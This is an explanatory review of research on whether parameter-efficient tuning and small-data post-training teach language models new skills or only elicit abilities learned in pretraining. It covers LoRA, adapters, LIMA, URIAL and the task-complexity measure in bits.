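# Whether parameter-efficient tuning teaches new skills or only elicits latent ones

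## What separates teaching a skill from eliciting one

Parameter-efficient tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task by training a small set of parameters, often equal to less than 1% of the model's total, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It often works nearly as well as retraining the whole model, which leaves open where the resulting ability came from. Tuning may have taught the model a new skill by adding mechanisms or information it lacked. Or it may have elicited a latent skill, one whose mechanisms were already in the model even though ordinary prompting did not reveal it.

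A company that wants to classify sentences about films as favourable or unfavourable might take a model pretrained on a great deal of English, train a few thousand parameters on labelled sentences, and get a good classifier. A few thousand parameters seem far too few to hold what a reader needs to know about English praise and complaint, including irony and double negatives. The model could probably already tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and the training supplied only the choice of distinction and the form of the answer. If the same method also produced a good classifier for reviews in a language absent from the pretraining text, this explanation would be less plausible.

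The question matters in practice because developers train their models to decline harmful requests after pretraining. If this later training mainly brings out or hides existing abilities, a small further update may bring the hidden ones back.

### From base model to tuned model

Pretraining, the long first stage, produces the base model. An optimiser adjusts all of the model's weights (the numbers its computations multiply and add) until the model predicts missing or next words well across a large body of text. Post-training is everything after that: supervised fine-tuning on pairs of inputs and desired answers, preference training towards outputs that people rate higher, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some check.

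Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a move from the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, that means about 350 gigabytes of new values for each task. Parameter-efficient methods were invented mainly to reduce this storage, so that one frozen model could serve many tasks. The question of whether they teach skills or elicit them came up along the way.

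### The tuning methods

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of these and trains only the extra ones, which need not match any real word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) tested this on Google's T5 models in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. For the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. Prompts of a hundred vectors matched full fine-tuning on a set of eight English comprehension tasks, but only with that largest model.

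Prefix-tuning trains vectors at every layer of the network that stand in for the internal activations real words would have produced. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, observed that putting "Barack" before a gap makes a model give "Obama" a much higher probability, with no change to its weights. They said it was far from obvious whether any context could steer a model through a whole task. At turning data tables into sentences, a prefix of about 0.1% of the model's size performed comparably to full fine-tuning. On news summaries, a prefix of that size scored lower than full fine-tuning, at 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

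Bottleneck adapters are small new layers inside the frozen network. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, placed two in each transformer layer. Each adapter shrinks a vector of d numbers to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d, and adds it to the original vector. That takes 2md + d + m trained numbers, or 99,136 when d is 768 and m is 64. Because the adapter starts near zero, the network begins training with almost its old behaviour. On GLUE, a benchmark of English sentence tasks, adapters on Google's BERT-Large scored 80.0 on average and full fine-tuning 80.4. (The plain word "adapter" now covers any small trained add-on to a frozen model.)

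Many of a transformer's steps compute Wx + b, where x is the incoming vector, W is a weight matrix and b is a constant vector called the bias. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the biases and the final classification layer, and adds nothing to the network. In BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, the biases are 0.09% of the parameters.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the method that practitioners use most widely on today's large models. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

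W = W₀ + (α/r) · AB

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A is d by r and B is r by k. The rank r limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change. The update is scaled by α/r, where α is a constant, so that changing the rank requires less retuning of other settings. Either A or B starts at zero, which makes their product zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model.

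*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical case, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16. A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 in all. The full matrix has 16,777,216, so LoRA trains 0.78% as many. Raising the rank lets LoRA express more changes, and at full rank on every matrix, with the biases trained too, it can express roughly what full fine-tuning can.

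### Where the elicitation reading came from

The reading grew out of a measurement unrelated to language. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how many parameters a training problem needs. Their toy problem has 1,000 parameters and requires only that the first hundred sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can change without spoiling a solution. The intrinsic dimension is the total number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions, here 1,000 − 990 = 10.

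Nobody can do that algebra for a real network. Li and colleagues instead froze the starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P, and trained only a short vector z in

θ = θ₀ + Pz

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" finds a network's intrinsic dimension by lengthening z, the vector of trained numbers, until the network reaches 90% of the score of ordinary training. A small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, needed about 750 trained numbers.

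In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta ran the same procedure with a pretrained language model's weights as θ₀. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of the score it gets when fully tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for a similar task on pairs of questions, which had about a hundred times as many training examples. They interpreted this count as a description length, meaning that less than a kilobyte is enough to specify the paraphrase task, given RoBERTa. They then pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates. The count fell steadily for all six tasks, although pretraining never used the tasks' data.

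These counts are estimates. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Under this definition, any bounded set of solutions has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full parameter count. A usable figure therefore depends on how much tolerance the experimenter allows, and on whether the optimiser finds a solution when the plane contains one. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat their numbers as upper bounds and think the true ones are probably much lower.

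Ben-Zaken and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning teaches a model new capabilities or exposes ones it learned in pretraining, and they took their results as support for the view that it mainly exposes them. On BERT-Base, training only the biases gave an average score of 82.4 across the GLUE tasks, compared with 82.3 for full fine-tuning and 62.1 for a frozen encoder. Even training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 78.5, which closes about four fifths of the gap between the frozen encoder and full fine-tuning.

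The individual results behind those averages support the claim less well. On the smallest dataset, with 2,500 training examples, BitFit beat full fine-tuning by 72.3 to 70.5. On one with 364,000 examples it lost, 84.0 to 87.1, and a separate experiment with growing subsets of a question-answering dataset showed the same reversal. One explanation is that a large dataset contains things the base model hasn't learned, and that training only the biases can't capture them. The wins on small datasets may also come from reduced overfitting, since BitFit changes fewer parameters. Ben-Zaken and colleagues did find a smaller gap between training and test error for BitFit. So a tie on 2,500 examples is weak evidence about what the base model already knew.

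Hu and colleagues drew LoRA's central hypothesis from the same line of work, reasoning that if adaptation needs few dimensions, the change to each weight matrix should have low rank. Biderman and colleagues point out that the tasks behind this hypothesis are fairly easy for modern models, and it may hold less well on harder ones.

### Three tests

Three tests help decide whether tuning taught a skill or elicited it. They are based on the information in the update, the state of the relevant parts of the model before tuning, and the effect of leaving the skill out of pretraining.

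The information test measures how much information the update carries. The number of trained parameters is a rough guide, because each may hold 32 useful bits or hardly any. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. The measure is meant to make precise the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that almost all knowledge and ability comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects style and format. If a task is hard to solve from scratch but a very short program solves it with the model's help, most of the needed information must have been in the model.

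The comparison with starting from scratch is essential because a small update can still teach a skill. The digit network started with random weights, so it had no latent skill at reading digits, yet training 750 numbers, about 3 kilobytes, took it to 90% of the usual score. An update that is small relative to the model can also be large in absolute terms. The 131,072 numbers of the rank-16 update worked out above take up 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each, about as much as a plain-text book of 40,000 words, and a LoRA run usually trains an update like this for every large matrix in the model. That leaves room for new information, though whether training adds any is a separate question.

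In the paraphrase result, the falling count over the course of pretraining is therefore stronger evidence than the figure of 207 alone, but it has two possible explanations. The skill may have formed during pretraining, or pretraining may have built general features from which a new skill is easily assembled. In the second case, the last assembly step is a small amount of teaching.

The parts test checks directly whether the components a tuned model relies on were present and doing relevant work before tuning. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) identifies single neurons in RoBERTa whose activity predicts, for example, whether a sentence is favourable. These neurons still predicted the answer far better than chance under random, untrained prompts. Adding noise to them hurt the model's accuracy much more than adding noise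 to randomly chosen neurons did. The noise experiment is needed as well as the prediction result because a neuron can correlate with an answer without contributing to it.

The absence test applies the same kind of update to a skill that pretraining did not supply. If the update works as well as before, it can teach, and its success elsewhere does not prove elicitation. If it fails, one still needs to check whether full fine-tuning succeeds on the same data, because the data may be at fault. It is hard to be sure that the skill was absent, since few people can search everything a large model trained on. Researchers get around this with invented tasks, languages known to be missing from the training data, or models they pretrain themselves. The early checkpoints of Aghajanyan and colleagues are a mild version of the last approach. For some tasks they could get no figure from the earliest checkpoints,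 either because full fine-tuning did no better than always guessing the most common answer, or because training the small set of parameters was unstable.

None of these tests gives a clear yes or no, because whether a skill is latent is a matter of degree. Ben-Zaken and colleagues' scores for BERT-Base rise gradually, from 62.1 with the encoder frozen to 76.6 after training one group of biases (0.01% of the model), 81.1 with two groups and 82.4 with all of them. Nothing in those scores marks a boundary between having the skill and lacking it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had the same difficulty with their definition, which needs cutoffs for a short program and a high score. They saw no principled way to set either cutoff, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

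Whether a skill counts as latent can depend heavily on the score required. Li and colleagues chose 90% of the baseline partly because fully matching a very well-tuned baseline could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has parameters. A skill might seem latent at 90% because training a few hundred numbers is enough, yet gaining the last few points could require training most of the model.

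## Alignment with a thousand examples, and the evidence that scores keep rising

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from an experiment that limited the number of training examples rather than the number of trained parameters. In 2023, chat assistants were usually built by instruction tuning on datasets that could contain millions of pairs of requests and answers, followed by preference training. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) dropped the preference training and used only 1,000 pairs. It applied full fine-tuning to the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMa, Meta's base model, so there was no limit on how much the weights could change.

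### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests with answers in a uniform style. They took 750 examples from websites: 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, 200 from wikiHow's how-to articles, and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 themselves in the voice of a helpful assistant and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set had about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly half a million words.

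The tuned model, also called LIMA, was tested on 300 new requests. Crowd workers saw its answer to each one beside a competitor's and chose the better answer, or neither. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model that had gone through preference training. It also beat a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57% of cases, but LIMA's results were still strong for so little data.

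The experiment was meant to test the hypothesis that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, which turns a base model into a helpful and harmless assistant, only teaches the model which of the many formats it has seen to use with its users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough, and for these requests it was. But the 1,000 examples contain half a million words, which could teach a good deal, so their success does not show that they taught nothing.

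A smaller follow-up experiment is better evidence that tuning elicits latent skills. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 written conversations and tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model how conversation works, and the first version could already refer back to earlier turns.

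In the same paper, training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, as graded for helpfulness by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Later critics challenged the finding that more data did not help.

### Chat behaviour with little or no training

If alignment mostly changes style, a base model and its aligned version should choose the same token most of the time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's aligned model, answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the Llama-2-7B base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at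 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

The tokens that ranked lower were mostly words like "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To", which change a paragraph's direction, begin a refusal or introduce a list. Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in one answer, were usually the base model's first choice as well. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

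This agreement overstates how similar the two models are. At each position the base model continues text that the chat model has written, and after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the natural continuation. The differences may also be complex even if they affect few tokens. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Working out which 5% to change, and to what, could still be very hard.

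Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids the problem because the base model writes the whole answer. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request: a general description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges in the desired style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The base Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller base Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored without the URIAL prompt.

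The URIAL prompt changes no weights, and its 1,011 tokens are far too few to teach a model about renewable energy, murder mysteries and the test's other topics. On the information test, this is much better evidence of elicitation than LIMA. How far the result generalises is less clear. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) retested the prompt on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short conversations. Base models with the prompt were competitive on the first turn, but they matched their official instruction-tuned versions only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. They did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

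Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the training examples need to include requests. They took the LIMA examples, including the 30 conversations, deleted the requests, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the answers alone. The model therefore saw good answers without learning which request each one belonged to. They evaluated it with AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers and a 50% win rate means equal quality. Against the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, the model tuned on answers alone won 43.3% of the time, and the untuned base model won 2.4%.

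So the base model must already have been able to match answers to requests, and Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this directly. Given a request, the base model assigned a higher probability to its proper answer than to a good answer to some other request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. By the parts test from before, then, the base model already had this skill. It failed to answer because it gave even more probability to text that wasn't an answer, such as another question.

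Tuning can produce general instruction following even when the training answers would not suit most requests. After training on 571 poems with their titles, Llama-2-7B wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and it won 22.9% of comparisons. Training on a thousand arithmetic word problems gave a win rate of 23.7%. But a model tuned on chess games produced chess games whatever the request, and won 2.1%.

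Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with three handwritten rules. The rules multiply the base model's probabilities so that stopping becomes more likely as the answer grows, tokens already used become less likely, and 15 particular tokens become more or less likely throughout. With all three rules the base model won 24.4% of comparisons, and with any one removed it won between 10.4% and 16.3%. The ability to answer questions could not fit into 15 adjusted tokens, so this is about the strongest evidence there is for elicitation. That evidence covers only a rough version of the behaviour, since 24.4% is well below parity.

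Llama-2's pretraining text may have contained instruction data, since Meta gives no guarantee that it didn't. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the work on OLMo-7B, whose makers did not intentionally include any, and reached similar conclusions. The results mean that a company that tunes a model to do one narrow job may end up releasing a general chatbot, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing the model as one.

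### Scores that keep rising

All of these experiments grade open-ended chat answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks whose results a program can mostly check. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier if a dataset ran out. The tasks were school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark, programming, following precise instructions, and multihop questions, which require chaining two facts.

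On every task the score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, each tenfold increase in examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The curve has no plateau, but each gain requires far more data than the last. In a later write-up of more than 2,000 tuning runs, Raghavendra wrote that further supervised examples are useful but expensive for the marginal improvement they bring. The fit was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics and code.

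Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each wrong answer by whether it contained an error of format, reasoning or, in mathematics, calculation. Format errors fell little after the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than format errors did.

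Scores that keep rising with more data contradict the idea that a handful of examples is enough to get the full benefit of tuning, but they don't show where the ability came from. The extra examples might teach a method of reasoning that the base model lacked, or they might make an unreliable one work more often. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data, and that larger models gained more from extra examples. Both results would occur if tuning elicits abilities learned in pretraining, but also if better pretrained models simply learn faster. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who restate the hypothesis in bits, reply that a task may need a great deal of information for its last few points even when a little is enough for most of the score.

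The experiment on new facts bears more directly on whether tuning teaches new skills. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. For the event that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, the direct question asks which artist that was, and the multihop question asks for her father's name. They compared the base model with a version tuned on 2,700 one-step and multihop questions about older facts. With the event supplied in the prompt, the base model got 34 of the 100 multihop questions right and the tuned version got 71. When they trained the event into the weights instead, the base model got 37 right and the tuned version 55.

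The earlier tuning contained none of the news, so it gave the model a way of using news. Some of that ability was probably latent. After tuning on the LIMA examples, which include no multihop training, the base model got 48 right with the event in the prompt. Learning to answer like an assistant therefore apparently accounts for 14 of the 37 extra points. The other 23 may reflect a newly taught procedure, or just the habit of writing down the intermediate fact first, which the multihop training demanded in every answer. Even without the events, the tuned version answered 32 of the direct questions and the base model 8, so some answers were either guessable or present in the pretraining text.

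### What the output layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked for the boundary between style and skill inside the network. A language model's last step multiplies its final internal vector h by a matrix W, the output layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze everything before that step in the Llama-2 base models and trained only a correction ΔW:

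scores = (W + ΔW) · h

ΔW was trained to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama-2-chat on the same text. Imitating the chat model instead of learning from a new dataset was meant to keep out knowledge that the chat model lacked. The correction can change which token the model outputs, but not the computation that produced h. It affects later computation indirectly, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the frozen layers process next.

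| Measure | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

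The new output layer matched Meta's full post-training on toxicity and dangerous requests, which is one reason to suspect that safety training is shallow. It closed only 53% and 62% of the gap on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it nearly matched full post-training at 7 billion parameters but fell well short at 13 billion.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model followed the same steps and got the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues consider this typical. They say the step-by-step layout is a matter of style, which the output layer can supply, while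 the addition depends on deeper layers.

That conclusion needs some care, because a latent skill can need changes deeper in the network before it shows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this objection, and see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can extract. Chen and colleagues measured how deep the change has to go, which does not show that Llama-2's post-training taught it arithmetic.

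### Style, skill and the choice of judge

Much of the dispute depends on how the models are scored. Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tried the URIAL prompt on Llama-2-7B. When GPT models graded the answers, the prompt closed about 91% of the gap between the base model and the chat model (from 2.90 to 4.33, compared with the chat model's 4.47). On GSM8K, it closed about 6% of the gap (from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0%). Anyone who saw only the GPT grades would have thought the prompt nearly matched the chat model. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the prompt closed 43% of the GSM8K gap for the 13-billion-parameter model, so it can help with arithmetic.

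Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the same judging instructions as Zhou and colleagues, it picked the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24%. It apparently favoured fuller, chattier explanations, whether or not they were correct. On multihop questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the model with specialised training by 57% to 20%, in line with its higher accuracy.

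LIMA's main judges were people, but they may not have been much harder to fool than GPT-4. In Zhou and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as crowd workers agreed with one another (82%). Most of the requests were for things like advice, recipes and stories, where tone and layout are a large part of what makes an answer good. The hypothesis holds up well for requests of that kind, but less well for mathematics and programming. Lin and colleagues tested both and found the open models weak on them, even with the URIAL prompt. They say tuning may still be necessary there.

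Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training for open models, made a similar complaint in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. But he argues that those gains often don't carry over to harder abilities, and that Meta would therefore never have trained its own chat models on the LIMA data alone. His counterexample is reinforcement learning on math problems, which leads a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for that change. On a slide for his post-training course, Lambert classes the hypothesis as the strong version of an outdated view of post-training as "just style transfer".

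Yet Lambert also thinks that post-training mostly elicits latent skills. He says that supervised training on as many as 14.3 million worked mathematics examples does worse than reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems, where the model tries different approaches and training reinforces the ones that succeed. If so few problems improve the model more, the approaches were probably already in the base model. He grants that Raghavendra and colleagues showed that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

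Lambert's position usefully separates two claims that the original hypothesis combined. The first is that the abilities come from pretraining, and the second is that bringing them out takes little work and changes little besides style. Raghavendra and colleagues have good evidence against the second claim but weaker evidence against the first, so someone could agree with Lambert that even a long and expensive post-training run is elicitation.

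### A thousand examples for reasoning

In early 2025 two groups claimed that about a thousand examples are enough for hard mathematics as well. *LIMO* (2025) reported that a model trained on 817 selected problems with worked reasoning scored 57.1% on the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems. Models trained on a hundred times as much data did worse. According to the paper, so few examples are enough only if the model gained enough knowledge of the subject in pretraining and the examples contain very good chains of reasoning.

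In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. When running the trained model, they appended the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, about two more problems out of thirty, without further training.

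These scores are objective, so the complaint about judges doesn't apply, but the starting model raises a different problem. Muennighoff and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Their 1,000 examples came on top of an unstated amount of earlier tuning, so the result can't show that pretraining alone supplied the skill. It does show that this particular model needed little further tuning to display the skill.

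The results also do not conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' curves, where 1,000 examples took Llama-3-8B to only 46.5% on much easier problems. If the examples elicit a skill, a model that already has more of it should need fewer of them, which is essentially LIMO's first condition. The thousand-example result is therefore at least as much about the starting model as about reasoning in general.

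Later work bears on these claims only indirectly. Lambert extended his doubts about LIMA to LIMO but was less critical of s1, because it is mainly about a method for getting longer reasoning out of a model, not whether small data is enough. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and aligned models consists of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may not be as superficial as the earlier findings suggested. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models and includes the "Wait" trick, repeated up to 12 times. It concludes that longer reasoning did not yet help on questions that depend on knowledge. One would expect this limit if the trick elicits what a model already knows, since more time to reason can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

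## How many bits it takes to adapt a model to a task

A thousand training examples, a 1,011-token prompt and a retrained output layer are all small in some sense, but you can't tell from raw counts which gives a model the least information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them on one scale in a paper released in February 2026 and published that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They treat whatever adapts a model as a computer program and estimate the length, in bits, of the shortest program that works.

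### Task complexity

A task, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that grades an output. For school arithmetic the inputs are word problems, and S gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average grade on inputs x drawn from p:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

The complexity of task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

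C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program has to contain everything it uses. One that solves 90% of school word problems must include enough English to read them, a way to plan the steps, and the arithmetic itself, so it is presumably very long. It can be much shorter if it may also read the weights θ of a language model, which do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

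Access to the model never makes the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore it. The saving is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest self-contained program for a task is 8 billion bits long, and the shortest one that can use the model is 40,000 bits long. The model then contains all but 40,000 bits of what the task requires.

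In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is low at a worthwhile score δ. No algorithm can compute either quantity in general, but the length of any program that reaches δ is an upper bound on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that reach δ.

### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

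A program's length depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and treat its libraries, including those that load and run language models, as part of the machine. They count only the script and any data or weights it carries. In theory, switching to another language changes every complexity by at most a fixed constant, but that constant could easily exceed 4,000 bits, the length of a small program. The smallest figures below are therefore specific to Python and its libraries.

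A prompt program puts the same text before every input. The text contains a few solved examples and, in the URIAL version, a description of the task. The program stores this text with arithmetic coding, a compression method that uses fewer bits for more predictable tokens. The language model supplies the probabilities, so a token with probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits. That is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for one in a thousand.

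A data program contains training examples in the same compressed form. It decodes a batch with the model's help, trains the model on that batch, repeats this for each remaining batch, and then answers the test questions with the tuned model. The experiments used subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples as well as the full training sets.

An adapter program stores trained LoRA weights at 16 bits per number. In the Bayesian-LoRA variant, training also chooses the rank r and the number of bits q for each matrix, so an update takes q × r × (d_in + d_out) bits, where d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at 4 bits per number takes 4 × 1 × 8,192 = 32,768 bits, or about 4 kilobytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the rank-16 update in the earlier example.

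The bit count covers only the finished program. For an adapter trained on all 395,000 arithmetic examples, it includes the adapter's weights but not the examples. This is the right way to count if the aim is to put an upper limit on how much new information the tuned model could have received, although it leaves out the effort of finding the program.

### Large gains from half a kilobyte

The experiments used Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The three tasks were school arithmetic (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following requests with checkable rules, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas (IFEval). BLEU scored the translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

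With an empty prompt, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. On IFEval, the models reached their best scores only with programs slightly longer than 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Much of the 4,358 bits is ordinary code. The shortest script in the study takes 2,080 bits, which leaves at most 2,278 bits, or 285 bytes, for anything about arithmetic. The decompressed text may be much longer, but the model could largely predict the extra words. Those 285 bytes are far too little to teach arithmetic to a model that doesn't know it, but enough to convey what a good answer looks like. The low starting scores suggest the same thing, because a base model with an empty prompt may continue a problem with something other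 than a solution, as Hewitt and colleagues found for requests in general.

Prompt programs gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at middle lengths, and adapter programs at the longest, even though adapters are usually thought of as small updates. Part of the adapter programs' length comes from counting 16 bits per number, which is probably more than an adapter uses. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored about 2 bits of random text per trained number, which may be below its true capacity. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies adapter compression directly. It also treats the frozen model as free side information and evaluates a compressed adapter by how the combined model behaves. Its rates, too, depend on the compression method and are not the lowest possible.

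The last few points of accuracy took many more bits than the first ones. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits, or 151 kilobytes. This program was about 275 times as long as the half-kilobyte one and scored 6.2 points higher. Even the largest programs did not do substantially better.

### Replies to earlier work

This curve supports Vergara-Browne and colleagues' reply to Raghavendra and colleagues about steadily rising scores. The reply reconciles such scores with the hypothesis but also weakens it. Without a fixed limit on length or score, a curve like this can make adaptation look more superficial or less so, but it can hardly refute the hypothesis.

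They also use their scale to reassess attempts to compress the changes from fine-tuning. In *BitDelta* (2024), Liu, Xiao and colleagues reduced the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per parameter with little loss in performance, which they took as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits, while the largest fine-tuning dataset in the new study, the arithmetic one, takes only 3 × 10⁷ bits.

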